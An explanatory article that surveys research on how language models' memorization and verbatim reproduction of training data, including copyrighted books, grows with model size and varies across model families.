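# How memorization of rare training examples grows with model size

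## What it means for a model to memorize a rare example

A model memorizes a training example when it retains information about that example beyond the general patterns it shares with others. A language model may reproduce a passage word for word, and an image classifier may correctly label a training photograph that it would have mislabeled if trained only on the rest of the data. Larger models memorize more than smaller ones trained on the same data, and they need fewer repetitions of an example to memorize it.

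Memorization matters for privacy and copyright because training data contains personal details and copyrighted works. It also matters for the theory of learning. Work since 2019, mainly through findings about rare examples, has made it hard to treat memorization as the opposite of generalization (good performance on data the model did not train on), as courses have long done.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

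A model is a mathematical function containing numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of memorization research, describes most machine learning as a search for the parameter values that give the lowest total loss over a set of training examples. Loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. A training example is a picture with a label such as "bobsled" for an image classifier, or a stretch of text for a language model.

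Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

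A modern language model cannot store all of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such a model can retain only a small part of that data verbatim.

### Why a probability corresponds to a number of bits

With logarithms to base 2, loss is the number of bits needed to write down an outcome using the model's predicted probabilities. An outcome with predicted probability p takes -log2 p bits, so a probability of 1/2 corresponds to one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 to ten.

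Arithmetic coding is a procedure that uses a model's predictions to compress a string. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The sender and receiver have the same predictive model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, giving each a piece as wide as its probability. A gets the piece from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that piece among the possible second letters in the same way, and I, which has probability 0.6 after an A, gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Each letter multiplies the interval's width by its probability, so the final width equals the probability of the whole string. The sender transmits the binary digits of a number inside the final interval. Each extra digit halves the range where the number could be, so it takes about -log2 p digits to specify an interval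 of width p.

Rounding adds very little to the length of the code. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, bound the length for an entire text at -log2 p plus 2 bits, where p is the model's probability for that text. The term -log2 p is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens, so training a language model to lower its loss is the same as training it to give its data a shorter code. Researchers rarely build the code itself, because the probabilities already give its length.

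If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 1/2, encoding the passage with the model takes 50 bits, and random sampling would produce it about once in 10^15 attempts. At a probability of 0.99 per token, encoding takes less than one bit, and sampling would produce the passage about three times in five. A memorized passage therefore has a very short code, but so does a passage that any competent model could predict, such as the whole numbers in order. Much of the difficulty in measuring memorization comes from telling these two cases apart.

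### The long tail

Most large datasets contain a few very common kinds of item and many rare ones. The standard idealization of this pattern is Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, so the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the first. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses a version with 50,000 kinds of item and a dataset of 50,000 samples.

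| Rank of the kind | Share of all data | Expected appearances in 50,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.8% | about 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.88% | about 440 |
| 100 | 0.088% | about 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.00018% | 0.09 |

In a draw of 50,000 samples, every kind of example below about rank 4,400 has an expected count of less than one. Each kind in this long tail is a negligible share of the data, but together they make up about a fifth of it. In a typical draw, some 37,000 kinds never appear, and about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind.

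For real data, Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, by angle, and by whether the bird is close up, in foliage or in the sky. These groups depend on how the learning algorithm represents its input, and need not match categories that a person would name. A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation.

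A singleton doesn't show how rare its subpopulation is. In a dataset of n examples, it may come from a group with a frequency of around 1/n, which is likely to appear again in new data, or from a group so rare that it will probably never appear again. Feldman calls the first kind atypical and the second an outlier. He proves that near-optimal accuracy on long-tailed data requires memorizing singletons, because the two kinds can't be told apart.

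In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) divide rarity more finely into classes with few examples, valid but unusual examples within a class that has many, and noise such as wrong labels. They object that existing work groups noise with unusual examples, so methods for suppressing one also discard the other.

### Two senses of memorization

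The more familiar sense is extractable memorization, in which the model produces the exact continuation of a training passage when given its start. A common test is to give the model the opening tokens of a passage, take its most probable token at every step, and compare the output with the original.

A model's output can match its training data even if the model hasn't memorized the matching text. Morris and colleagues point out that a model asked for 2^100 may produce the right 31 digits by doing the arithmetic, whether or not the answer appeared in its training data. Short continuations can also match without memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open language model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 10-token continuations from comparable articles outside its training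 data about 24% as often as continuations from articles in the training data. They therefore require a comparison with similar unseen text before anyone calls a match memorization.

The other sense looks at what a single example contributes. Leave-one-out memorization is the model's performance on an example when that example was in the training set, minus its performance when it was not. For a classifier, Feldman's definition amounts to

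mem(i) = P(correct label for i | trained with i) - P(correct label for i | trained without i)

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the initial parameter values. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it trained on it. A score near 0 can arise in two ways: either the rest of the data was enough to get the example right, or the model fails on it even after training on it.

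The same definition works with any measure of performance, not just whether the model predicts the correct label. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses the share of next tokens that a language model predicts correctly. Researchers call memorization defined this way "label memorization" for classifiers and "counterfactual memorization" for text.

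Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models trained on a given document with the rest. This avoids retraining a large model once for every example, which nobody does in practice. Published scores of this kind are therefore averages over random subsets of the data, a measure closely related to the formula above. They don't measure overfitting, which begins when performance on new data starts to get worse during training. Usynin and colleagues stress that a model can memorize examples while its performance on new data is still improving.

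The extraction test and the leave-one-out score often disagree. GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 suggestions that its programming assistant Copilot had made to employees for long quotations from the training data. It counted 41 as recitations, each matching at least 10 different files. The extreme case was the GNU General Public License, a standard legal notice for free software, which Copilot suggested as the start of an empty file. The licence had appeared in training more than 700,000 times. This is clearly memorization by the extraction test. But Copilot would almost certainly recite the text just as well if one copy were deleted from the training data, so the leave-one-out score of any single copy must be close to zero.

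GitHub did not run that second experiment, but Zhang and colleagues measured the pattern in news articles. Among some 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower leave-one-out scores (a correlation of -0.39). Two boilerplate notices about stock options, almost identical except for the company and prices, scored about 0.04, while an article in all capital letters scored 0.65.

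A model can memorize an example almost completely by the leave-one-out measure and still be unable to reproduce it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated leave-one-out scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In the "bobsled" class, the pictures scoring near 0 are typical, while those near 1 are atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. A classifier trained on one of the high-scoring pictures labels it a bobsled, and a classifier trained without it almost never does. But a classifier outputs only a label, so no prompt will make it return the photograph. The score also does not measure how much of the picture the parameters store. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more.

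*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) connects exact reproduction to leave-one-out memorization. The first works as an estimate of the second if the model could not have produced the string without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated string but not for a short or simple one. The estimate also fails for duplicated text, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training data. Counting all 700,000 copies of the licence as one example would presumably give it a high leave-one-out score.

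A model can show detectable signs of having trained on a text and still be very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used membership inference, a technique for inferring from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Their method compares the model's loss on the text with the losses of reference models that did and did not train on it. Of the 1,000 texts that the method flagged most strongly for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 had been in the training set. Extracting the easiest of those with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

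### Two ways to compare model sizes

Whether larger models memorize more depends on whether the training data grows with the model. A fixed-data comparison uses the same training data for models of different sizes. A compute-optimal comparison increases the data in proportion to the parameters, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 makes the best use of a given amount of computation.

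Hayes and colleagues did both, using models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters trained on web text. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million examples, membership inference succeeded more often with each increase in size. When each model instead trained on a compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, success no longer rose steadily with size. The table gives the compute-optimal scores as the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance.

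| Parameters | Compute-optimal score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected a roughly flat line and offer only tentative reasons for the jagged one they found, including small differences between training runs. The dips at particular model sizes may mean little. The contrast with the fixed-data result is more informative, because they repeated the fixed-data experiment 16 times with different random seeds and still found the rise on average.

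Training models of different sizes on the same data isolates the effect of size. A model with a hundred times the parameters then has a hundred times as many parameters per training token. The compute-optimal comparison keeps that ratio constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is closer to how developers scale up in practice, although many now use far more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on more than 90 times as many. Several findings about memorization and size change direction between the two comparisons, so a result from one does not carry over to the other.

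Larger models store more details of individual examples than smaller models trained on the same data. Yet researchers also think larger models tend to learn simpler hypotheses, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Requential Coding* that larger models compress to smaller sizes than smaller models with the same loss. One would expect the opposite if larger models store more exceptions.

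## How much more text larger language models reproduce

Counting the passages that models can reproduce gives the most direct evidence that larger models store more of their training data. Most such counts follow the procedure that Carlini, Lee and colleagues applied to several model families in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022).

### The standard test

Researchers split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and give the model the prefix. The model continues it by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The passage counts as extractable only if every token of the output matches the suffix, and the extraction rate is the share of tested passages that are extractable. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, a 50-token suffix averaged 127 characters, or about 25 words.

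The share of text a model reproduces depends heavily on which passages are tested. The 2022 tests drew mainly on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of books, web pages, code and other text. Testing the largest model on all of it would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers used samples. A uniformly random sample shows how much of the dataset a model can reproduce, but it contains almost no passages that occur hundreds of times, so they built a second sample, balanced by length and number of copies. For each length it had, for example, 1,000 passages that occur 6 to 8 times and 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times. The balanced sample is useful for comparing models and conditions, but its extraction rates are much higher than those for ordinary training text, so they don't show how much of the Pile a model has memorized.

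### From a yes-or-no test to a probability

Greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage because of a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, one of a family of open models trained on the Pile. The correct token was the most probable one for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token and never returned to the original text, although every later correct token would have ranked first if the 37th had been right. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

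The probabilistic version of the test computes this percentage directly. The model processes the real passage once and outputs a probability for each token, and the researchers multiply the probabilities for the suffix:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × ... × P(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

The chance of at least one exact match in n attempts is then 1 - (1 - p)^n. In the Pythia example, an exact match takes about six attempts on average, and 13 attempts give a 90% chance of one.

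Even if a model assigns 90% probability to each correct token, its chance of generating a 50-token suffix is only about 0.5%. A long suffix therefore has a noticeable chance of appearing only if the model assigns nearly every token in it a probability close to 100%.

Hayes and colleagues applied both versions to 10,000 passages of Enron company emails from the Pile. The greedy rates were 0.76% for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% for the 2.8-billion model and 3.07% for the 12-billion model. Counting every suffix that sampling could produce raised the rate to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion model and 16.07% for the 12-billion model. The greedy test therefore misses more in the larger model, 13 percentage points compared with about 8 in the 2.8-billion model. The higher rates are upper limits because they include suffixes that would take an impractical number of attempts to produce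 and some that a model might produce without having memorized them.

The number of attempts alone does not explain most of the matches. With up to 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from outside the training data. The greedy and probabilistic tests can also rank models differently by how much they memorize. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile, but a lower probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

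### The 2022 results

Carlini and colleagues ran the greedy test on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same dataset, the Pile. On the balanced sample, the extraction rate rose by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A straight line fitted the extraction rate against the logarithm of model size almost perfectly, though there were only four data points. The line rises by about 32 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, a 48-fold increase in parameters.

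One of the test prompts is a list of quotations that breaks off after "A new idea is first". The 6-billion-parameter model completed the remark, which the list credits to William James, and continued correctly into the next quotation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model got the opening words right, then changed the ending and credited the quotation to George Bernard Shaw. The smallest model soon began repeating one phrase. The smaller models' answers were often on topic and grammatical but did not match the text.

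Larger models also predict unseen text better, so matches would increase somewhat even without memorization. To measure this effect, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of similarly sized models that OpenAI had trained on a different set of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, while the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40%. GPT-2's rate also did not grow with model size, and most of its matches were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

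This control shows that the growth did not come simply from larger models predicting text better in general. If it had, the larger GPT-2 models would have improved as well. The growth depended on the GPT-Neo models having trained on the Pile, but the comparison can't separate text they stored from text they predicted well after learning from similar material in the same dataset.

The extraction rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, for passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times. Passages with only a few copies were rarely extracted. Longer prefixes raised the rate too, from 33% at 50 tokens to 65% at 450 tokens for the 6-billion-parameter model. A model may therefore have stored a passage even if a test fails to extract it, because a longer prefix might have succeeded.

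Larger models also reproduced more of the uniformly random sample, which represents typical text in the Pile, but the effect of size was much smaller. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the smallest model reproduced the last 50 about 4% of the time, and the largest, 48 times its size, about 7%. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced them 2% of the time. The 19-point figure that people usually quote comes from the sample full of heavily duplicated text.

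Larger models also memorized more in the other families the researchers tested, but the amount varied widely between families. Meta trained its OPT family on data that overlaps with the Pile, yet the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Meta had removed duplicates before training, which may explain part of the gap, but small differences in the data may also have mattered.

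### Two hundred books

Average rates are a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model reproduces. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied the probabilistic test to 200 whole books and 14 models whose parameters are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

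They started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%. That threshold is equivalent to about ten bits of surprisal for the whole suffix, or an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

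The threshold seems strict enough. When the researchers tested Meta's open Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed. No other suffix had a probability above 10^-13 percent.

The table gives percentage coverage for six of the books. Meta trained the different sizes within each Llama generation on largely the same data. The table also includes Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B for comparison.

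| Book | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 2 (13 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 5.2 | 12.5 | 71.8 | 12.5 | 88.8 | 26.9 |
| *The Hobbit* | 1.1 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 68.7 | 10.6 |
| *Ulysses* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 1.4 |
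| *The Goldfinch* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| *The Duchess War* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Larger models reproduce much more of some books but hardly any more of others. Coverage of *The Great Gatsby* rose from 5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 72% in the 70-billion-parameter version, while coverage of *The Duchess War* stayed at 0.1%. Most of the 200 books resemble *The Duchess War*. The heavily memorized ones tend to be famous, and their text probably appears in many places besides Books3.

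An average over random passages hides how much a model has memorized of particular books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages, yet its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%. Given a few words of the opening line, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

The trend with size has exceptions, mostly among books that no model has memorized much. With a stricter threshold of 50%, Pythia 12B covered 0.26% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel, and Llama 3.1 70B covered only 0.12%. Differences this small are weak evidence for or against an effect of size.

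Models of about the same size can also differ widely in how much text they reproduce. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek 67B. Newer Llama models usually reproduced more than older ones of similar size. Some of the differences between developers may come from how often each book appeared in the training data, which most developers have not disclosed.

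All these figures are lower limits, as in the 2022 study. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. For several books, however, coverage levelled off well short of the whole text as prefixes got longer.

These results mainly concern text with many copies. Larger models reproduce much more of a famous book, but models of all sizes reproduce very little of obscure books exactly. A larger model may still have learned more from a rare passage than a smaller model did, since reproducing 50 tokens exactly is a demanding test.

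### Growth within families and gaps between them

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families with known training data. They used greedy decoding with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens, and tested up to 300,000 passages from each part of each family's training data. In every family, larger models reproduced more.

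The next table uses their counts. The last column shows the factor by which the number of reproduced passages grows when parameters increase tenfold, calculated from the smallest and largest model in each row. The counts can't be compared between rows because the researchers tested different numbers of passages for each family.

| Family | Sizes | Passages reproduced, smallest to largest model | Growth per tenfold increase in size |
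| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 160M to 12B | 2,278 to 10,647 | 2.3 times |
| OLMo 1 | 1B to 7B | about 5,800 to 11,300 | 2.2 times |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 39,219 to 96,284 | 1.8 times |
| OLMo 3 | 7B to 32B | about 164,000 to 245,000 | 1.8 times |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 22,855 to about 31,400 | 1.6 times |
| StarCoder | 1B to 7B | about 427,000 to 525,000 | 1.3 times |

Larger models reproduce more text in all six cases, but no single growth rate fits them all. The rate can also vary within a family. Pythia's count nearly quadrupled between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, then rose by about a quarter between 1 billion and 12 billion.

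Reproduction rates differ much more between model families than between model sizes within a family. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the passages, up to 100 times the rate of OLMo 1. Code may be easier to reproduce because it is repetitive and follows strict rules.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a closer comparison because one organization developed all three generations. At both 7 and 32 billion parameters, OLMo 3 reproduced a smaller share of its training passages than OLMo 2 did, although it is the more capable model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its larger training set of about 6 trillion tokens. That is plausible, since a model of fixed size should retain a smaller share of more data. But the researchers tested each generation on samples of its own training data, so the kinds of text differed too. A smaller share of a larger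 dataset can also be more memorized text in total.

In most model families, ordinary prose made up a larger share of the reproduced passages as models grew. In Pythia, it rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion, though code and similar material remained the large majority. Within a family, the average frequency of the tokens in reproduced passages also fell as models grew, so larger models reproduce rarer text as well as more text. The frequency counts are approximate because they are based on a different tokenizer from the one most of the models use.

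Models with the same size, training data and similar general ability can still memorize different amounts of text, depending on how they are trained. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same sources, including book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. One model learned to predict text from left to right, while the other also practised filling in a missing middle section from the text on both sides. The two did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the left-to-right model reached the 0.1% threshold on 3,279 of the tested 32-token passages, compared with 2,230 for the other model. For excerpts repeated 128 times, the order reversed.

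### Estimating size from famous texts

If model size affects memorization strongly enough, it should be possible to estimate a model's parameter count from how much text it has memorized. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) does this with 37 well-known public-domain texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The idea is that every large training set contains many copies of such texts, so models should differ little in their exposure to them.

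The method asks each model for the next word after fragments of 4 to 24 tokens, at 100 random positions per text and length. It records the accuracy both directly and after subtracting the model's accuracy on four obscure recent works, which partly removes the effect of general skill at prediction. This gives 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, reduces them to one score z, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. An exponential curve then converts the score to a size:

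estimated parameters = 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion

Nikolić fitted the curve to 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, and it accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of their size. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate fell between half and twice its true size.

This accuracy is surprising because models of similar size can differ greatly in their coverage of the same book. Part of the reason is probably that single-word prediction changes gradually as a model improves, whereas a modest improvement per token can move a 50-token suffix from far below the threshold to above it. Averaging over 37 texts also evens out differences in how often a model trained on any one of them.

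The method works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, Nikolić gives only a lower bound on total size. The bounds were correct for all 16 models he tested, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. He also gives lower bounds for commercial models with undisclosed designs, including 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot check these figures without the true sizes. If a developer had deliberately suppressed its model's recall of famous texts, the model would also look smaller than it is.

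## Whether larger models store more text or predict it better

The 2022 comparison with GPT-2 could not show which passages larger models had stored and which they could predict after learning from similar text in the Pile. In other studies, researchers have tried to distinguish the two.

### Two reasons for a likely continuation

Bayes' rule shows where the probability in an extraction test can come from. For a prefix p and a suffix s,

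P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

P(s) is the probability of the suffix, averaged over the prefixes it might follow. The remaining factor, P(p | s) / P(p), equals P(s | p) / P(s), which is how many times more likely the suffix is after its own prefix than after text in general. It is large when the suffix is closely tied to that prefix.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by" followed by "John Doe". A model could give this ending a high probability just because John Doe is a common placeholder name, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. An unusual product code, by contrast, is very unlikely in general, so if a model gives one a high probability, that must come from the code's link to the prefix.

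A strong link between a passage and its continuation does not prove that a model has stored the text either. The numeral XLIV is far more likely after "XLI, XLII, XLIII" than elsewhere, but a model needs only the rule for Roman numerals to produce it.

When researchers know how the data was generated, they can distinguish exactly between learning its rules and storing examples. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar allows 2 million six-token strings. A model that knows the grammar perfectly and nothing else needs log2(2,000,000), or about 21 bits, to encode each string. A model that encodes a training string in fewer bits must have stored something specific to that string. Early in training, models of three sizes approached 21 bits on both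 training and held-out strings. After much longer training, the smallest model was still close to 21 bits, while the largest used fewer bits for training strings and more for held-out strings. Researchers can't calculate this baseline for natural language, so they have to estimate it.

### Retraining without the passage

The most direct estimate is the counterfactual memorization score, which needs models that never trained on the passage. Comparing one model trained with the passage to one trained without it isn't enough, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, random differences between training runs obscure the effect of one document. Training a separate pair for each of the 2 million documents in one of their datasets would also take more than 4 million runs. They instead trained 400 models on random subsets of the data, and about 100 of these gave much the same ranking as all 400.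 But those models had only 112 million parameters, and few researchers could train even 100 models with tens of billions.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, reduced the computation needed by removing many passages at once. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and tested whether it completed the next 25. For each model, they then deleted the passages it had completed from the training data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch.

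When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. They picked a few of these at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates every time. In the strictest version, they deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed passage. The new model then completed only about 1% of the passages, and a larger share of those were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So a model can often reproduce a passage without training on an exact copy, but almost never without training on text that overlaps with it.

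The smallest original model completed 76,648 passages and the largest completed 175,813. The share that models could still complete after retraining without the exact copies stayed roughly stable across sizes. At every size, at least 60% of the completions were lost, which is about 46,000 passages for the smallest model and 105,000 for the largest. Some would have been lost in any retraining because of chance differences between runs, but the increase suggests that larger models did store more of the text itself.

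The 40% figure depends on the setup. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It completed 74.4% of their test passages without having trained on exact copies.

Larger models also seem better at reconstructing a text from altered copies. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, such as a blog post about Google's Willow quantum chip, and trained existing models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each. For one text, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original word for word. Small models often failed with other alterations, and larger ones generally did better.

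### A test without retraining

Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. They call a passage "prior-aware memorized" if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m

P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition is the usual one, that the model is likely enough to produce the suffix. They set m at 1% for suffixes of 4 tokens and 0.01% for suffixes of 50. The second condition requires the suffix to depend on its own prefix. To estimate P(s), they place the suffix after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data and average the probabilities:

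P(s) ≈ [P(s | q1) + P(s | q2) + ... + P(s | q5000)] / 5000

There is no natural value for the threshold n, so each model's threshold is the average of the same ratio for a few stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

To compare the ratio with counterfactual memorization, they chose 50 Wikipedia passages that end in a name. Some names were common ("United States of America" appeared about 500 times), and others appeared only once. For each passage, they retrained a 124-million-parameter model without that passage but kept the name's other appearances. The ratio and the counterfactual score had a correlation of 0.71, which is reasonable agreement, but from only 50 passages and one small model.

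They then tested OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 to 13 billion. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The failure rate was highest for names, many of which belonged to politicians, celebrities and countries. About 40% also failed in a sample from a 2023 extraction contest, although each passage occurs only once in the Pile. A passage with no exact duplicate can still have a common ending or many close variants.

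The number of sequences that met both conditions rose with model size, but their share of all extractable sequences generally fell. By this measure, larger models store more text, but extraction rates overstate the increase because a growing part of the text they reproduce is text they could have predicted anyway. Tiwari and colleagues consider this consistent with the retraining experiments. Those experiments confirm that models can complete text without an exact copy, but the share was stable across model sizes, whereas Tiwari and colleagues found that it changed.

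I would trust the direction of this result more than the percentages.

The threshold n is based on only seven short phrases and five longer passages. It also differs between models, so it could account for part of the trend. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that small models also tend to have lower ratios. For 50-token suffixes, only 4 to 29 passages in the OPT models met both conditions, so the shares for long text are based on very small counts.

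The published scores are also puzzling. The ending of "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of 3. Taken literally, this means the model is a third as likely to write Jaworski's name after a random piece of training text as after the name's own prefix, which is hard to believe. The scores may be per-token averages, or rescaled in some other way. If so, a suffix can fail the test without being common in the ordinary sense.

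The test can also err in the other direction, by labeling predictable text as memorized. A list of Roman numerals rarely follows random text, so its continuation could easily pass as memorized when the model is only continuing the sequence. The test is also a post-hoc check of passages the researcher already has, so it doesn't establish a limit on what someone could extract with other prompts.

### Duplicated text and rare text

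Even if larger models store more text, the extra text isn't necessarily rare. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examines passages whose 32-token suffix Pythia models reproduced when given the 32-token prefix, and sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Rule | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recited | More than five copies in the training data | Software licences, website boilerplate, liturgy |
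| Reconstructed | A repeating or counting pattern | Chapter indexes, numbered code |
| Recollected | Everything else | Legal and religious text, code templates |

Recited text made up the majority at every model size. All three groups grew as models got larger, but recollected text grew fastest, from 4.49% of the total at 70 million parameters to 11.34% at 12 billion.

This result and the falling share that Tiwari and colleagues found can both be right, even though this one looks like evidence that larger models store more rare text. "Recollected" means only that a passage has few exact copies and follows no simple pattern. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that many of these passages are slight variations on common ones, such as different translations of a religious text. A larger model that predicts better from near-duplicates would therefore reproduce more "recollected" text even if it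 stored no more isolated passages.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that 94% of the memorized passages they sampled from Pythia 6.9B occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, which means many times over the whole of training. Of the remaining 6%, 54% were templates whose variable part was usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% were number sequences or repetitions, and 8% combined several frequent patterns. In some cases, a version of the model saved before it reached the passage could already produce it. Huang and colleagues concluded that memorization of a passage after one exposure is probably an illusion. Morris and colleagues likewise found that, with enough training data, the extraction rate for training text falls to the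 rate for unseen text.

Some evidence suggests that models learn the two kinds of text differently. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimated how training updates change the loss on individual passages, mainly in Pythia 1B. Updates from other data tended to undo what the model had learned about recited passages, so it needed repeated copies to keep them. The same updates had little effect on recollected passages on average, which may be why a few copies were enough. The study covered only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the updates at saved points in training. The researchers also failed to reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

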